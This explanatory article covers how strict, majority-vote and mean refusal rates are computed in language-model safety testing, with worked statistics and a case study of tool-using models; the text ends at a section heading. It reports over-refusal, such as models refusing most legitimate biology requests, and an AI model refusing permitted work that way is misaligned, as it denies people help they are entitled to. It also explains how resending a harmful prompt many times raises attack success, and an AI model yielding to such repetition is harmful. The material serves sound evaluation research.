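# Strict and majority-vote refusal rates in language model safety testing

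## How refusals are counted, and why one response per prompt is not enough

Strict and majority-vote refusal rates are two ways to summarise how often a language model (a program that generates text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) refuses harmful requests. Developers train most public models to refuse requests for help with, say, building a weapon or breaking into a computer, but a model can refuse a request once and comply with the same words a minute later. Testers who collect several responses to each request therefore need a rule for when the request counts as refused. The strict rule requires every response to be a refusal, while the majority rule requires more than half. A third option, the mean, gives each request partial credit in proportion to its share of refusals. The choice of rule can change the published figure for the same model by tens of percentage points.

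### How a refusal test runs

A refusal test starts with a set of harmful requests, or prompts, to send to the model. Researchers often take these from public collections. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, combined two such collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and kept 876 prompts after removing duplicates and near-duplicates. Larsen used the plain requests, without the extra text that attackers append to get past a model's training.

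The tester sends each prompt to the model, stores the response, and then determines whether it is a refusal, meaning that the model declined to do what the prompt asked. People can read a few hundred responses, but a large test produces tens of thousands, so testers usually rely on a judge, which is a program that labels each response. In most cases the judge is another language model. Larsen gave the judge a rubric with three labels. REFUSE covers responses that decline or redirect the user towards safety, PARTIAL covers responses that give limited information with caveats or warnings, and COMPLY covers direct answers. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), a paper about models that operate software tools, defines the judge as a function that returns 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

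The number of labels can affect the reported refusal rate. To report a single percentage, a tester has to decide whether a partial answer with a warning counts as a refusal, and two teams can decide differently. Judges also make mistakes, which distort the results of some counting rules more than others.

The last step is to divide the number of refusals by the number of responses. If the judge labels 80 of 100 responses to harmful prompts as refusals, the refusal rate is 80%. Larsen says safety benchmarks usually collect one response per prompt, with fixed settings.

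### The rates that testers report

Many evaluations report the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, instead of the refusal rate. Halloran notes that the safety evaluation of Meta's Llama 3 models used this measure, called the violation rate. With one response per prompt and a judge that chooses between two labels, the refusal rate and the violation rate add up to 100%.

Neither figure shows whether the model is useful, since a program that declined every message would have a perfect refusal rate. Testers therefore also run harmless prompts, preferably ones that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The share of these that the model refuses is the false refusal rate. It can't be calculated from the refusal rate because it comes from a different set of prompts. Halloran's formula for the refusal rate divides by all prompts, including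 harmless ones, so the result can reach 100% only if every prompt in the set is harmful.

The attack success rate comes from security testing, where the tester plays the attacker. It is the share of harmful requests on which the attack works. The attacker may rephrase the request, put it in a story or add text that confuses the model. In the simplest case, the attacker sends the request once, unchanged, and any response other than a refusal counts as success. The attack success rate then equals the violation rate.

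The violation rate and the attack success rate can differ in practice, because judges in attack studies often check for harmful content rather than refusals. A garbled or off-topic response is neither a refusal nor harmful, so it raises the violation rate but not the attack success rate. Attackers can also try more than once. Studies that allow for this report the attack success rate at k attempts (ASR@k), which is the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that usually refuses can therefore still have a high ASR@k.

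### Why the same prompt draws different responses

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position.

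The decoder usually samples from the possible tokens instead of always picking the most probable one, so a token with a probability of 10% comes up about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the highest-scoring token has a probability of about 64% and the lowest about 2%. With the same scores, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these probabilities to 87% and 0.1%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 45% and 8%. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, remove the least likely tokens before sampling.

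Each token a model samples can change the rest of the response, because every new token depends on the text so far. Suppose that, after some harmful prompt, the model assigns a 90% probability to a token that begins an apology and 10% to a token that begins an answer. About one response in ten will begin to answer. Real refusals rarely depend on a single token, and a response that starts out helpfully can still turn into a refusal a sentence later. The per-prompt refusal probability, p, is the chance that one response to a prompt, under fixed settings, is a refusal, taking all the possible responses into account. A test with one response per prompt records a single draw, so it can record a refusal both for a prompt with a p of 0.6 and for a prompt with a p of 1.

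Fixing the random seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but the result still rests on one sampled response per prompt. Decoders pick tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value, the seed. The decoder lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. With the same seed, model, prompt and computing conditions, the draws repeat and so does the response. A different seed gives another sample, in which some of the refusals might have been answers.

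Responses to the same prompt can differ even when the temperature is set to zero, although this setting removes the random draw. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so it cannot use zero. Most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method known as greedy decoding.

The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. No individual user controls the batch size, because it depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens have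 almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one scores higher, and the texts differ from that point on.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, ran one harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the computation so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix made the server slower, and few testers control the servers they use.

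These rounding effects are much smaller than the effect of ordinary sampling. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sent thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service and reported that the divergences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions. Rounding matters mostly for prompts where the model is close to the boundary between refusing and complying. It can also affect the judge if the judge is a language model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judging among the workflows that rely on the false assumption that greedy decoding is repeatable.

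Providers do not promise repeatability either. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort", and Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the system configuration match. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its software development kit that responses can vary even at a temperature of 0.0.

Testers may not be able to set the temperature on some newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values produce an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say the same settings can trigger errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. Greedy testing may therefore be impossible on such models, and the practical way to learn how much their responses vary is to collect several.

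Testing at temperature zero has another drawback, even where a model allows it. Halloran points out that models in real use generate text by sampling. A test at temperature zero measures the model under a setting that many users never encounter, and it can miss a harmful answthat sampling would produce one time in ten.

### Three rules for counting several responses

A tester who collects several samples per prompt must choose how to combine the judge's labels into one percentage. Halloran sets out three ways to do this. Let m be the number of samples per prompt.

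The strict refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts for which all m responses are refusals, so a single compliant response counts as a failure on that prompt. The majority refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts for which more than half of the m responses are refusals, so an even split does not count. The mean refusal rate is the share of responses to each prompt that are refusals, averaged over the prompts.

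An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A tester sends four harmful prompts to a model ten times each.

| Prompt | Refusals out of 10 | Strict rule | Majority rule | Mean rule |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| A | 10 | refused | refused | 1.0 |
| B | 9 | not refused | refused | 0.9 |
| C | 6 | not refused | refused | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | not refused | not refused | 0.0 |
| **Refusal rate** | **25 of 40** | **25%** | **75%** | **62.5%** |

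The rules disagree only on the mixed prompts, B and C, which each draw both refusals and non-refusals. Prompt A passes and D fails under all three rules. B and C get full credit under the majority rule and none under the strict rule, so the two rates differ by 50 percentage points. The mean falls between them here. The majority rule is more generous than the mean in this table because it counts both nine refusals and six refusals as a pass, although Halloran calls the mean the least stringent of the three.

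Suppose the tester had collected only one response per prompt, and that the model's chances of refusing match the table. A would yield a refusal and D would not, so the result would depend on B and C. For the same model, the tester would have a 54% chance of reporting a 75% refusal rate, a 42% chance of reporting 50%, and a 4% chance of reporting 25%.

With a larger set of prompts, most of that luck would average out and the single-response figure would settle near the mean, but it still wouldn't show how refusals are distributed across prompts. A model that refused four prompts 7, 6, 6 and 6 times out of ten would also have a mean refusal rate of 62.5%, but its majority rate would be 100% and its strict rate zero. Someone who repeated each request ten times would get at least one non-refusal on every prompt from that model, and on three of the four from the model in the table.

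The three rates in the table describe the same forty responses from one model. A user who picks one of the four prompts at random and sends it once has a 62.5% chance of a refusal. A user who sends a prompt ten times and needs only one answer is refused every time on just one of the four prompts. The 75% rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses more often than not, which matches neither user's experience. These differences raise the question of how much a reader can conclude about the model's safety from a report that gives only one of the rates.

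## What each rule computes, and how the gap depends on the model

The strict, majority and mean refusal rates all come from the same counts, so a reader who knows one of them can put limits on the others. Those limits depend on how many samples the tester draws and on whether the model's non-refusals fall on a few prompts or many.

### The formulas

Suppose a test has H harmful prompts. As before, m is the number of samples per prompt and p is the per-prompt refusal probability. Let r be the number of refusals among the m responses to one prompt.

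| Rule | What the tester calculates | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | number of prompts with r = m, divided by H | average of p^m |
| Majority | number of prompts with r > m/2, divided by H | average chance that more than m/2 of m draws are refusals |
| Mean | sum of r/m over the prompts, divided by H | average of p |

The middle column gives the result of one run of the test, and the right-hand column gives the average over many runs, provided the samples are independent. The chance that the first two responses are both refusals is then p × p, and the chance that all m are refusals is p^m.

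The chance of exactly j refusals is C(m,j) × p^j × (1−p)^(m−j), where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of m. Under the majority rule, the chance that the prompt counts as refused is the sum of this expression over every j above m/2. With ten samples, j runs from six to ten.

The average of p^m also appears in research on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service, introduced it as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The strict refusal rate is pass^k with k equal to m and a refusal counted as a success.

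These formulas divide by H, while Halloran divides by the total number of prompts. The difference did not affect Halloran's refusal results, because they came from a test set that contained only attacks.

Halloran's rule does not count a five-to-five tie as a refusal, which lowers the majority rate for prompts near the boundary. At p = 0.6, ten samples split evenly about 20% of the time, so the expected majority rate is 63.3%, but it would be 83.4% if ties counted as refusals. An odd number of samples avoids ties. With nine samples, the expected rate at p = 0.6 is 73.3%, so adding a tenth would lower it by ten percentage points with no change in the model.

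The assumption that trials are independent can fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual calculations for repeated trials are valid when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. An agent that deletes a file on its first attempt can't delete it on the second unless the tester restores it in between. In an extreme case, a service might store its first response to each prompt and return it every time. Each prompt would then get either m refusals or none, and the three rates would be identical however variable the model was.

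### Which rate is highest

The strict rate can never exceed the majority rate or the mean. If all m responses to a prompt are refusals, the prompt passes both the strict and majority rules and counts as 1 in the mean. Any other prompt counts as 0 in the strict rate but may still add to the majority rate and the mean.

The majority rate can be higher or lower than the mean. With ten samples and p = 0.5 on every prompt, the mean is 50% and the majority rate is 37.7%, partly because of ties. At p = 0.8, the mean is 80% and the majority rate is 96.7%. The majority rule rounds each prompt up to a full refusal or down to none, so it raises the score of a model that usually refuses and lowers the score of one that usually complies.

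With one sample per prompt, the three rules give the same figure. With two, the majority rule matches the strict rule, because more than half of two is both. With three or more, all three rules differ, and the strict and majority rates move in different directions as the number of samples grows.

Adding samples to an existing test can lower the strict rate but never raise it, because a prompt counts as refused only if every response to it is a refusal. At p = 0.99, the expected strict rate is 99% with one sample, 90.4% with ten and 36.6% with a hundred.

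As the number of samples per prompt grows, the majority rate instead approaches the share of prompts with p above one half. A prompt with p = 0.6 has a 63.3% chance of showing a majority of refusals with ten samples, and about a 97% chance with a hundred. A prompt with p of exactly one half stays close to a coin toss. With very many samples per prompt, a model that complied 40% of the time on every harmful prompt would therefore have a majority rate of almost 100% and a strict rate close to zero.

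Strict rates from tests with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable. Means can still be compared, because the expected value of the mean is the same for any m and extra samples only make the estimate more precise.

### How the gap moves as a model improves

In the simplest case, a model has the same refusal probability p on every prompt, so its mean refusal rate is p. The table gives the strict and majority-vote rates for ten samples per prompt, with the gap and ratios calculated from unrounded rates. A strict failure is a prompt that draws at least one non-refusal, and a mean failure is a single non-refusal.

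| p (= mean) | Strict | Majority | Gap, majority minus strict (points) | Ratio, majority to strict | Ratio, strict failure rate to mean failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 37.7% | 37.6 | 386 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 63.3% | 62.7 | 105 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 85.0% | 82.1 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 96.7% | 86.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 99.8% | 65.0 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | >99.9% | 40.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
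| 0.99 | 90.4% | >99.9% | 9.6 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

As p rises from one half, the gap widens to a peak of about 87 percentage points at p = 0.77, then closes. The majority rate rises early because refusals need to be only modestly more likely than not to form a majority in most sets of ten responses. The strict rate stays near zero until p is high, because ten refusals in a row are unlikely at moderate values. Above 0.77, the majority rate is already close to 100%, and the strict rate catches up.

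The gap can therefore widen even when a model improves. A model that moves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.8 refuses more often and scores better under all three rules, but its gap more than doubles.

The ratio of the majority rate to the strict rate falls steadily towards 1 over the same range, reaching 1.1 at p = 0.99. The choice of rule makes a larger difference to the failure rates at that point. Under the mean rule, 1% of responses count as failures because they are not refusals, while under the strict rule, 9.6% of prompts count as failures because they drew at least one such response.

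The ratio of those two failure rates rises towards m as the model improves. It equals (1 − p^m)/(1 − p) = 1 + p + p² + … + p^(m−1), a sum of m terms that each approach 1 as p does. When non-refusals are very rare, almost every one falls on a different prompt. Each then makes a whole prompt fail under the strict rule but counts as only one response in m under the mean.

Majority failures become rare much faster, because a prompt needs at least five non-refusals out of ten. At p = 0.99 that happens about once in 41 million prompts. A test with a few hundred prompts would almost certainly report a majority refusal rate of 100% both for this model and for one with p = 0.999, although the second complies a tenth as often. The strict rule distinguishes them, giving 90.4% and 99.0%.

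The peak also depends on the number of samples. The gap between the mean and the strict rate is p − p^m, which is largest when p equals m^(−1/(m−1)). That is 0.77 for ten samples and 0.95 for a hundred. At p = 0.99, for example, the gap is 8.6 points with ten samples and 62.4 points with a hundred.

### Why the spread across prompts matters as much as the average

In real models, p varies from prompt to prompt. A model may refuse some requests every time and others only some of the time, and this variation can change the strict rate as much as a large change in the mean refusal rate. Three invented models, each with a mean refusal rate of 90%, show the effect.

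| Model | How p varies | Mean | Majority, 10 samples | Strict, 10 samples | Strict, 100 samples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even | 0.9 on every prompt | 90% | 99.8% | 34.9% | <0.01% |
| Graded | follows a Beta(9,1) curve | 90% | 97.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| Split | 1 on 90% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A Beta curve is a standard way to describe how probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, its average is a/(a + b), so Beta(9,1) averages 0.9. Under Beta(9,1), most prompts have probabilities close to 1, with half of all prompts above 0.926, and a few have low probabilities.

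*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) gives a formula for the average of p^k under such a curve. The formula multiplies k fractions. The first is a/(a + b), and each later one adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of the one before it. For Beta(9,1) and ten samples, the product is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × ... × 18/19. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving 9/19, or 47.4%.

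The strict and majority rules rank these models in opposite orders. The even model has the best majority rate and the worst strict rate, and the split model has the reverse. The even model spreads its non-refusals across all prompts, so a set of ten responses usually contains at least one but almost never a majority. The split model's non-refusals all occur on the same tenth of the prompts, which fail under every rule, and the other prompts have none.

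Neither ranking is correct for every purpose. Someone who picks a prompt at random and sends it once has a 10% chance of getting past each of the three models. Someone who sends each prompt up to ten times will get past the even model on 65.1% of prompts, but past the split model on only 10%. The split model's weakness is easier to find and describe, because the model complies at the first attempt with every request in one group. If that group covers the most dangerous requests in the set, a strict rate of 90% is little evidence that the model is safe.

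For independent samples and a given mean refusal rate, the expected strict rate is lowest under the even model, where it equals the mean raised to the power m, and highest under the split model, where it equals the mean itself. The lower limit holds because p^m curves upwards, so prompts above the average add more to the strict rate than prompts equally far below it take away. If a developer reports a mean refusal rate of 90%, the expected ten-sample strict rate could be anywhere from 34.9% to 90%. At a mean of 99%, the range narrows to between 90.4% and 99%.

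*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) put 38 topics to each model through three personas, although its prompts were about opinions rather than harmful tasks. When the personas asked directly, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations, but it refused all three personas on only three topics (7.9%). If its chance of refusing had been the same for every topic, it would have refused all three personas on under 3% of topics. If it had refused whole topics consistently, the figure would have been close to 29.8%. The actual result is much nearer to the first figure than to the second.

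Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the strict rate has to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because a power of the average generally differs from the average of the powers. A tester who takes the shortcut of raising the overall mean to the power m gets the lower limit, which is 34.9% for all three models in the table and far too low for the split model.

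A similar difference can reveal samples that are not independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that repeated trials are more likely to all succeed when they share a hidden condition, such as a fault that affects every trial. It recommends checking for such conditions before treating repeated samples as independent. In a refusal test, the tester should make the comparison within each prompt, because differences between prompts produce the same pattern even when every sample is independent.

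The spread also determines how the strict rate falls as m grows. The rate falls exponentially on any one prompt, but its average over prompts can fall much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for repeated attacks. Under Beta(9,1), the strict rate with m samples is 9/(9 + m), so with a hundred samples the graded model still refuses every time on 8.3% of prompts, while the even model does so on practically none.

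For this reason, a higher average does not guarantee a narrower gap. If a developer trains the split model to refuse another 5% of the prompts every time, its gap stays at zero. If the training instead makes the model refuse those prompts half the time, the mean rises to 92.5% while the strict rate barely moves from 90%, leaving a gap of about 2.5 points. For any spread, the gap between the mean and the strict rate is at most m − 1 times the share of responses that are not refusals. With ten samples and a mean of 99.9%, it can't exceed 0.9 points.

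### Estimating the strict rate for fewer samples than the tester drew

The strict rate depends on m, the number of responses sampled per prompt, so tests with different m should be compared at the same number of samples. A tester who drew m responses per prompt can estimate the strict rate for any smaller number, k. If r of a prompt's m responses were refusals, the estimate for that prompt is C(r,k)/C(m,k). The average over all prompts is the estimated strict rate at k.

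There are C(m,k) ways to pick k of the m responses, and C(r,k) of those picks contain only refusals. The formula divides the second count by the first. Each pick is a fair sample of k responses, so the result equals p^k on average, which makes the estimate unbiased.

For example, a model might refuse a prompt in nine of ten responses. There are 252 ways to pick five of those responses, and 126 of them avoid the single non-refusal, so the estimate at k = 5 is 50%. A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, raises the observed share of refusals, 0.9, to the fifth power. This gives 59.0%, and the method's estimates are too high on average.

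The table applies both methods to the four prompts in the earlier example, which drew 10, 9, 6 and 0 refusals out of ten.

| k | Unbiased estimate of the strict rate | Plug-in estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| 5 | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 33.9% |

At k = 1 the strict rate equals the mean refusal rate, and at k = 10 the unbiased estimate equals the observed strict rate. The values in between show how quickly the chance that the model refuses every time falls as someone repeats the request.

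Milletarì and Kundu attribute the plug-in estimate's bias to reused responses. Raising r/m to the power k is equivalent to drawing k responses from the m and putting each back before the next draw, so the same refusal can be counted several times as if it were new. For a prompt with p = 0.9, the true chance of ten refusals in a row is 34.9%, but the plug-in estimate from ten samples averages 50.6%.

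The same problem arises when the tester wants the chance of at least one success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the subset method for programming tasks, found that the plug-in estimate consistently underestimates that chance. In a safety test, "at least one success" would mean at least one non-refusal, so the plug-in estimate makes the model look safer whether the tester reports that chance or the chance that the model refuses every time.

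*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, still uses the plug-in estimate because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. Zero is too low for a prompt that the model sometimes refuses. But over repeated tests, the unbiased estimate's low and high errors average out, unlike those of the plug-in estimate.

The subset method also makes better use of the data. If p is 0.9, averaging over all subsets of five from ten samples gives an estimate with less than half the variance of one from a single set of five. However, the method cannot be used when k is larger than m, the number of samples. For those cases, Tironi and colleagues recommend fitting a curve to the spread of p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes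 that approach to attack success.

More responses per prompt can't make up for a small number of prompts. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each and got an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as separate evidence gave a standard error (a measure of the likely error in the average) of 2.5 points. Accounting for the attempts coming from only 20 tasks raised it to 7.3 points. The larger figure applies if the tester wants to generalise to other tasks of the same kind. For a statement about those 20 tasks alone, the only error comes from the randomness of the attempts, and more attempts reduce that error.

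### What ten refusals out of ten establish

A prompt that passes the strict rule may still have a substantial chance of drawing a compliant response. Let q = 1 − p be the chance that one response is not a refusal. The probability that ten responses are all refusals is then (1 − q)^10, which is above 5% whenever q is below about 25.9%. Ten refusals out of ten are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a compliance chance of up to about 26%.

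This limit is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a range for a probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model's chance of producing harmful output, and notes that the lower limit is zero when the sample contains no harmful responses. So ten refusals out of ten are consistent with any compliance chance from zero to 26%. A standard error calculated from the observed share would be zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish that the model always succeeds.

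Tighter limits require many more samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the harm rate is 1%, it takes 299 trials for the chance of seeing no harmful output to fall below 5%. The calculation is the same as for ten samples, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 trials. When no trial produces harmful output, the rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3 divided by the number of trials.

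Few testers could collect 299 samples for every prompt. For the 876 prompts in Larsen's set, that would come to about 262,000 responses. Rarer failures are even harder to detect. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of the chance that a well-trained model produces an unsafe response to a prompt. Ten samples would reveal such a failure about once in 100,000 tests.

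Pooling the prompts limits only their average compliance chance. If a model refuses each of 100 prompts ten times out of ten, the 1,000 refusals limit that average to about 0.3%. One of those prompts could still have a compliance chance of 26%, because it would add only 0.26 points to the average.

Generalising to prompts outside the test requires a further correction, because responses to the same or similar prompts tend to resemble each other. Kaur divides the number of responses by the standard factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten responses per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. Kaur calls this an approximation and asks testers to publish the number of responses per prompt and the correlation with the result.

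A strict rate below 100% leaves the same uncertainty about the prompts that passed. If a model has p = 0.9 on each of 100 prompts, it will refuse all ten times on about 35 of them. A developer who treated those 35 as solved and trained only on the other 65 would be separating the prompts by chance.

### Harmless prompts and the model that refuses everything

Halloran also defines strict, majority and mean rates for harmless prompts. The strict acceptance rate is the share of harmless prompts with no refusals among the m responses. Its expected value is the average of (1 − p)^m over the harmless prompts.

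A model that refuses everything scores 100% on strict refusal and 0% on strict acceptance, and a model that never refuses scores the reverse. With ten samples per prompt, a model that refused at random half the time, regardless of the prompt, would score about 0.1% on each, although its mean refusal and mean acceptance rates would both be 50%. To score well on both strict rates, a model has to refuse harmful prompts and accept harmless ones every time.

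Real models can come close to refusing everything in a particular field. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and found three that refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. Across the full set, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark calls these "strict refusal" rates, where "strict" refers to how a single response is classified. Direct and indirect refusals count as strict, while partial compliance counts only towards a separate, lenient rate. The figures don't measure whether a model would refuse the same prompt ten times in a row.

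Strict acceptance is as sensitive to small probabilities as strict refusal. Suppose that extra safety training raises a model's chance of refusing each harmful prompt from 95% to 99%, and its chance of refusing each harmless prompt from 0.5% to 3%. With ten samples, strict refusal rises from 59.9% to 90.4%, while strict acceptance drops from 95.1% to 73.7%. The mean refusal rate on harmful prompts would rise by 4 points, and the mean acceptance rate on harmless prompts would fall by 2.5.

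The two strict rates do not deserve equal weight in every setting, because an unnecessary refusal and a harmful response have different consequences. A programmer who gets an unnecessary refusal can usually send the question again, and at a 3% refusal rate the second attempt will almost always work, so the mean false refusal rate is closer to what the programmer experiences. An attacker may need only one compliant response to a harmful request, which makes the strict refusal rate closer to what matters in that case.

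## A direct comparison of the three rules on tool-using models

In the May 2025 paper that defined the three rules, Halloran applied all of them to the same responses. The models had tools for reading and changing files on a user's computer, and the requests were malicious but politely worded. In the two cases that Halloran discusses at length, the strict refusal rate was 17 to 47 percentage points below the other two rates.

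### The requests, the models and the judge

Halloran used the file-system server from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. The server gives a model ten tools for tasks such as reading, editing, moving and finding files.

Halloran and a colleague, Brandon Radosevich, had earlier found that models often react more to the wording of a request than to its aim. Llama-3.3-70B refused requests that contained words such as "hack" or "steal", but carried out the same requests once those words were removed. For the 2025 paper, Halloran therefore collected malicious requests in a casual tone, without the usual warning signs. The requests come from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the final wording. In one, the user asks for a quick look at a program's log files because they might contain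 hints about login credentials.

The collection has 1,150 malicious requests, of which Halloran set aside 115 for testing. There are also 1,035 harmless requests for training and 171 for testing.

Halloran tested six open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 families. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Halloran also trained extra versions of two of them to reason through maths problems, making eight models in all. Each model answered every test request ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

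A small classifier trained to recognise refusals labelled the responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger language model and one of the six being tested, rechecked some of the labels. A response that warned the user but then offered to help counted as a non-refusal.

Some studies take a vote among judges instead of among responses. *RefusalBench* had three judge models label each response and took the most common label, with ties going to the more restrictive one.

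### Two ways to make the models refuse

Halloran tried two remedies, alone and together. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. For malicious requests, the preferred response was a fixed refusal message and the rejected one was the set of tool commands for the attack. For harmless requests, the preferred response used the right tool and the rejected one used its opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it.

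The other remedy, RAG-Pref, leaves the model unchanged and adds examples to the prompt. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant text and gives it to the model with the user's request. For each request, RAG-Pref finds the most similar harmless and malicious examples in the training data. The prompt then instructs the model to follow the harmless examples and avoid responding like the malicious ones.

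The malicious examples seem to matter a great deal. Halloran also tested ordinary retrieval, which supplied only harmless examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the strict refusal rate with RAG-Pref was 73.4%, 40 times the rate with ordinary retrieval. This implies a rate of about 1.8% with ordinary retrieval, well below the 23.8% the model reached without any examples.

DPO and RAG-Pref used the same training data. Halloran describes RAG-Pref as reminding the model, at the time of the request, of what it learned during DPO.

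### How far apart the rates were

Without either remedy, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest strict refusal rate of any model, at 23.8%. DPO raised its rate to 34%, RAG-Pref to 73.4%, and the two together to 79.8%.

The reasoning models gained little from DPO. Halloran extended the training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 15 passes through the data to 90, and its strict refusal rate only doubled from a very low base. The rate reached 19.3% with RAG-Pref and 24.8% with DPO and RAG-Pref together. The smallest models, by contrast, gained more from DPO than from RAG-Pref.

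Halloran divided each model's majority and mean refusal rates by its strict rate, then averaged the ratios over the models.

| Condition | Majority divided by strict | Mean divided by strict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original models | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| RAG-Pref | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DPO and RAG-Pref | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For two models, Halloran gives all three rates.

| Model and remedy | Majority | Mean | Strict |
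|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO and RAG-Pref | 99.1% | 97% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, RAG-Pref | 66.1% | 64.3% | 19.3% |

The majority rate is higher than the mean in both rows, although Halloran calls the mean the least stringent rule. In the first table's averages, the majority rate is lower than the mean because most of the models refused less than half the time.

Converting these percentages into numbers of prompts shows where the models failed, but the percentages do not fit a test set of 115 prompts. With 115 prompts, 84 strict refusals would give 73.0% and 85 would give 73.9%, so 73.4% is impossible. With 109 prompts, the rates of 73.4%, 79.8%, 19.3% and 24.8% match 80, 87, 21 and 27 prompts. Only about 11% of percentages with one decimal place match a whole number out of 109, so four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The 23.8% for the original Llama-3.1-8B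 is slightly off, since 26 out of 109 is 23.853%, which rounds to 23.9%.

The most likely explanation is that six prompts dropped out of the analysis. They could not have changed the result much. The strict refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B with both remedies would have been 75.7% if the model had failed on all six and 80.9% if it had passed on all six.

Llama-3.1-8B with both remedies refused 87 of the 109 prompts every time and gave at least one non-refusal on each of the other 22. Only one of those 22 had enough non-refusals to fail the majority rule. The mean refusal rate of 97% corresponds to about 33 non-refusals in 1,090 responses. At least five of them came from the prompt that failed the majority rule, which leaves at most 28 for the other 21 prompts. At least 14 of those 21 must therefore have had exactly one non-refusal in ten responses.

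Halloran expresses the same results as odds. The model appears to comply with about one request in 111 under the majority rule and one in 33 under the mean, but it complies with more than one in five under the strict rule. Halloran describes the strict rate as two orders of magnitude higher than the majority rate and one order higher than the mean, but it is about 22 times the majority rate and 7 times the mean.

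The odds also count different things, since "one in 33" is a share of responses and "one in five" is a share of requests.

### The 60% release threshold

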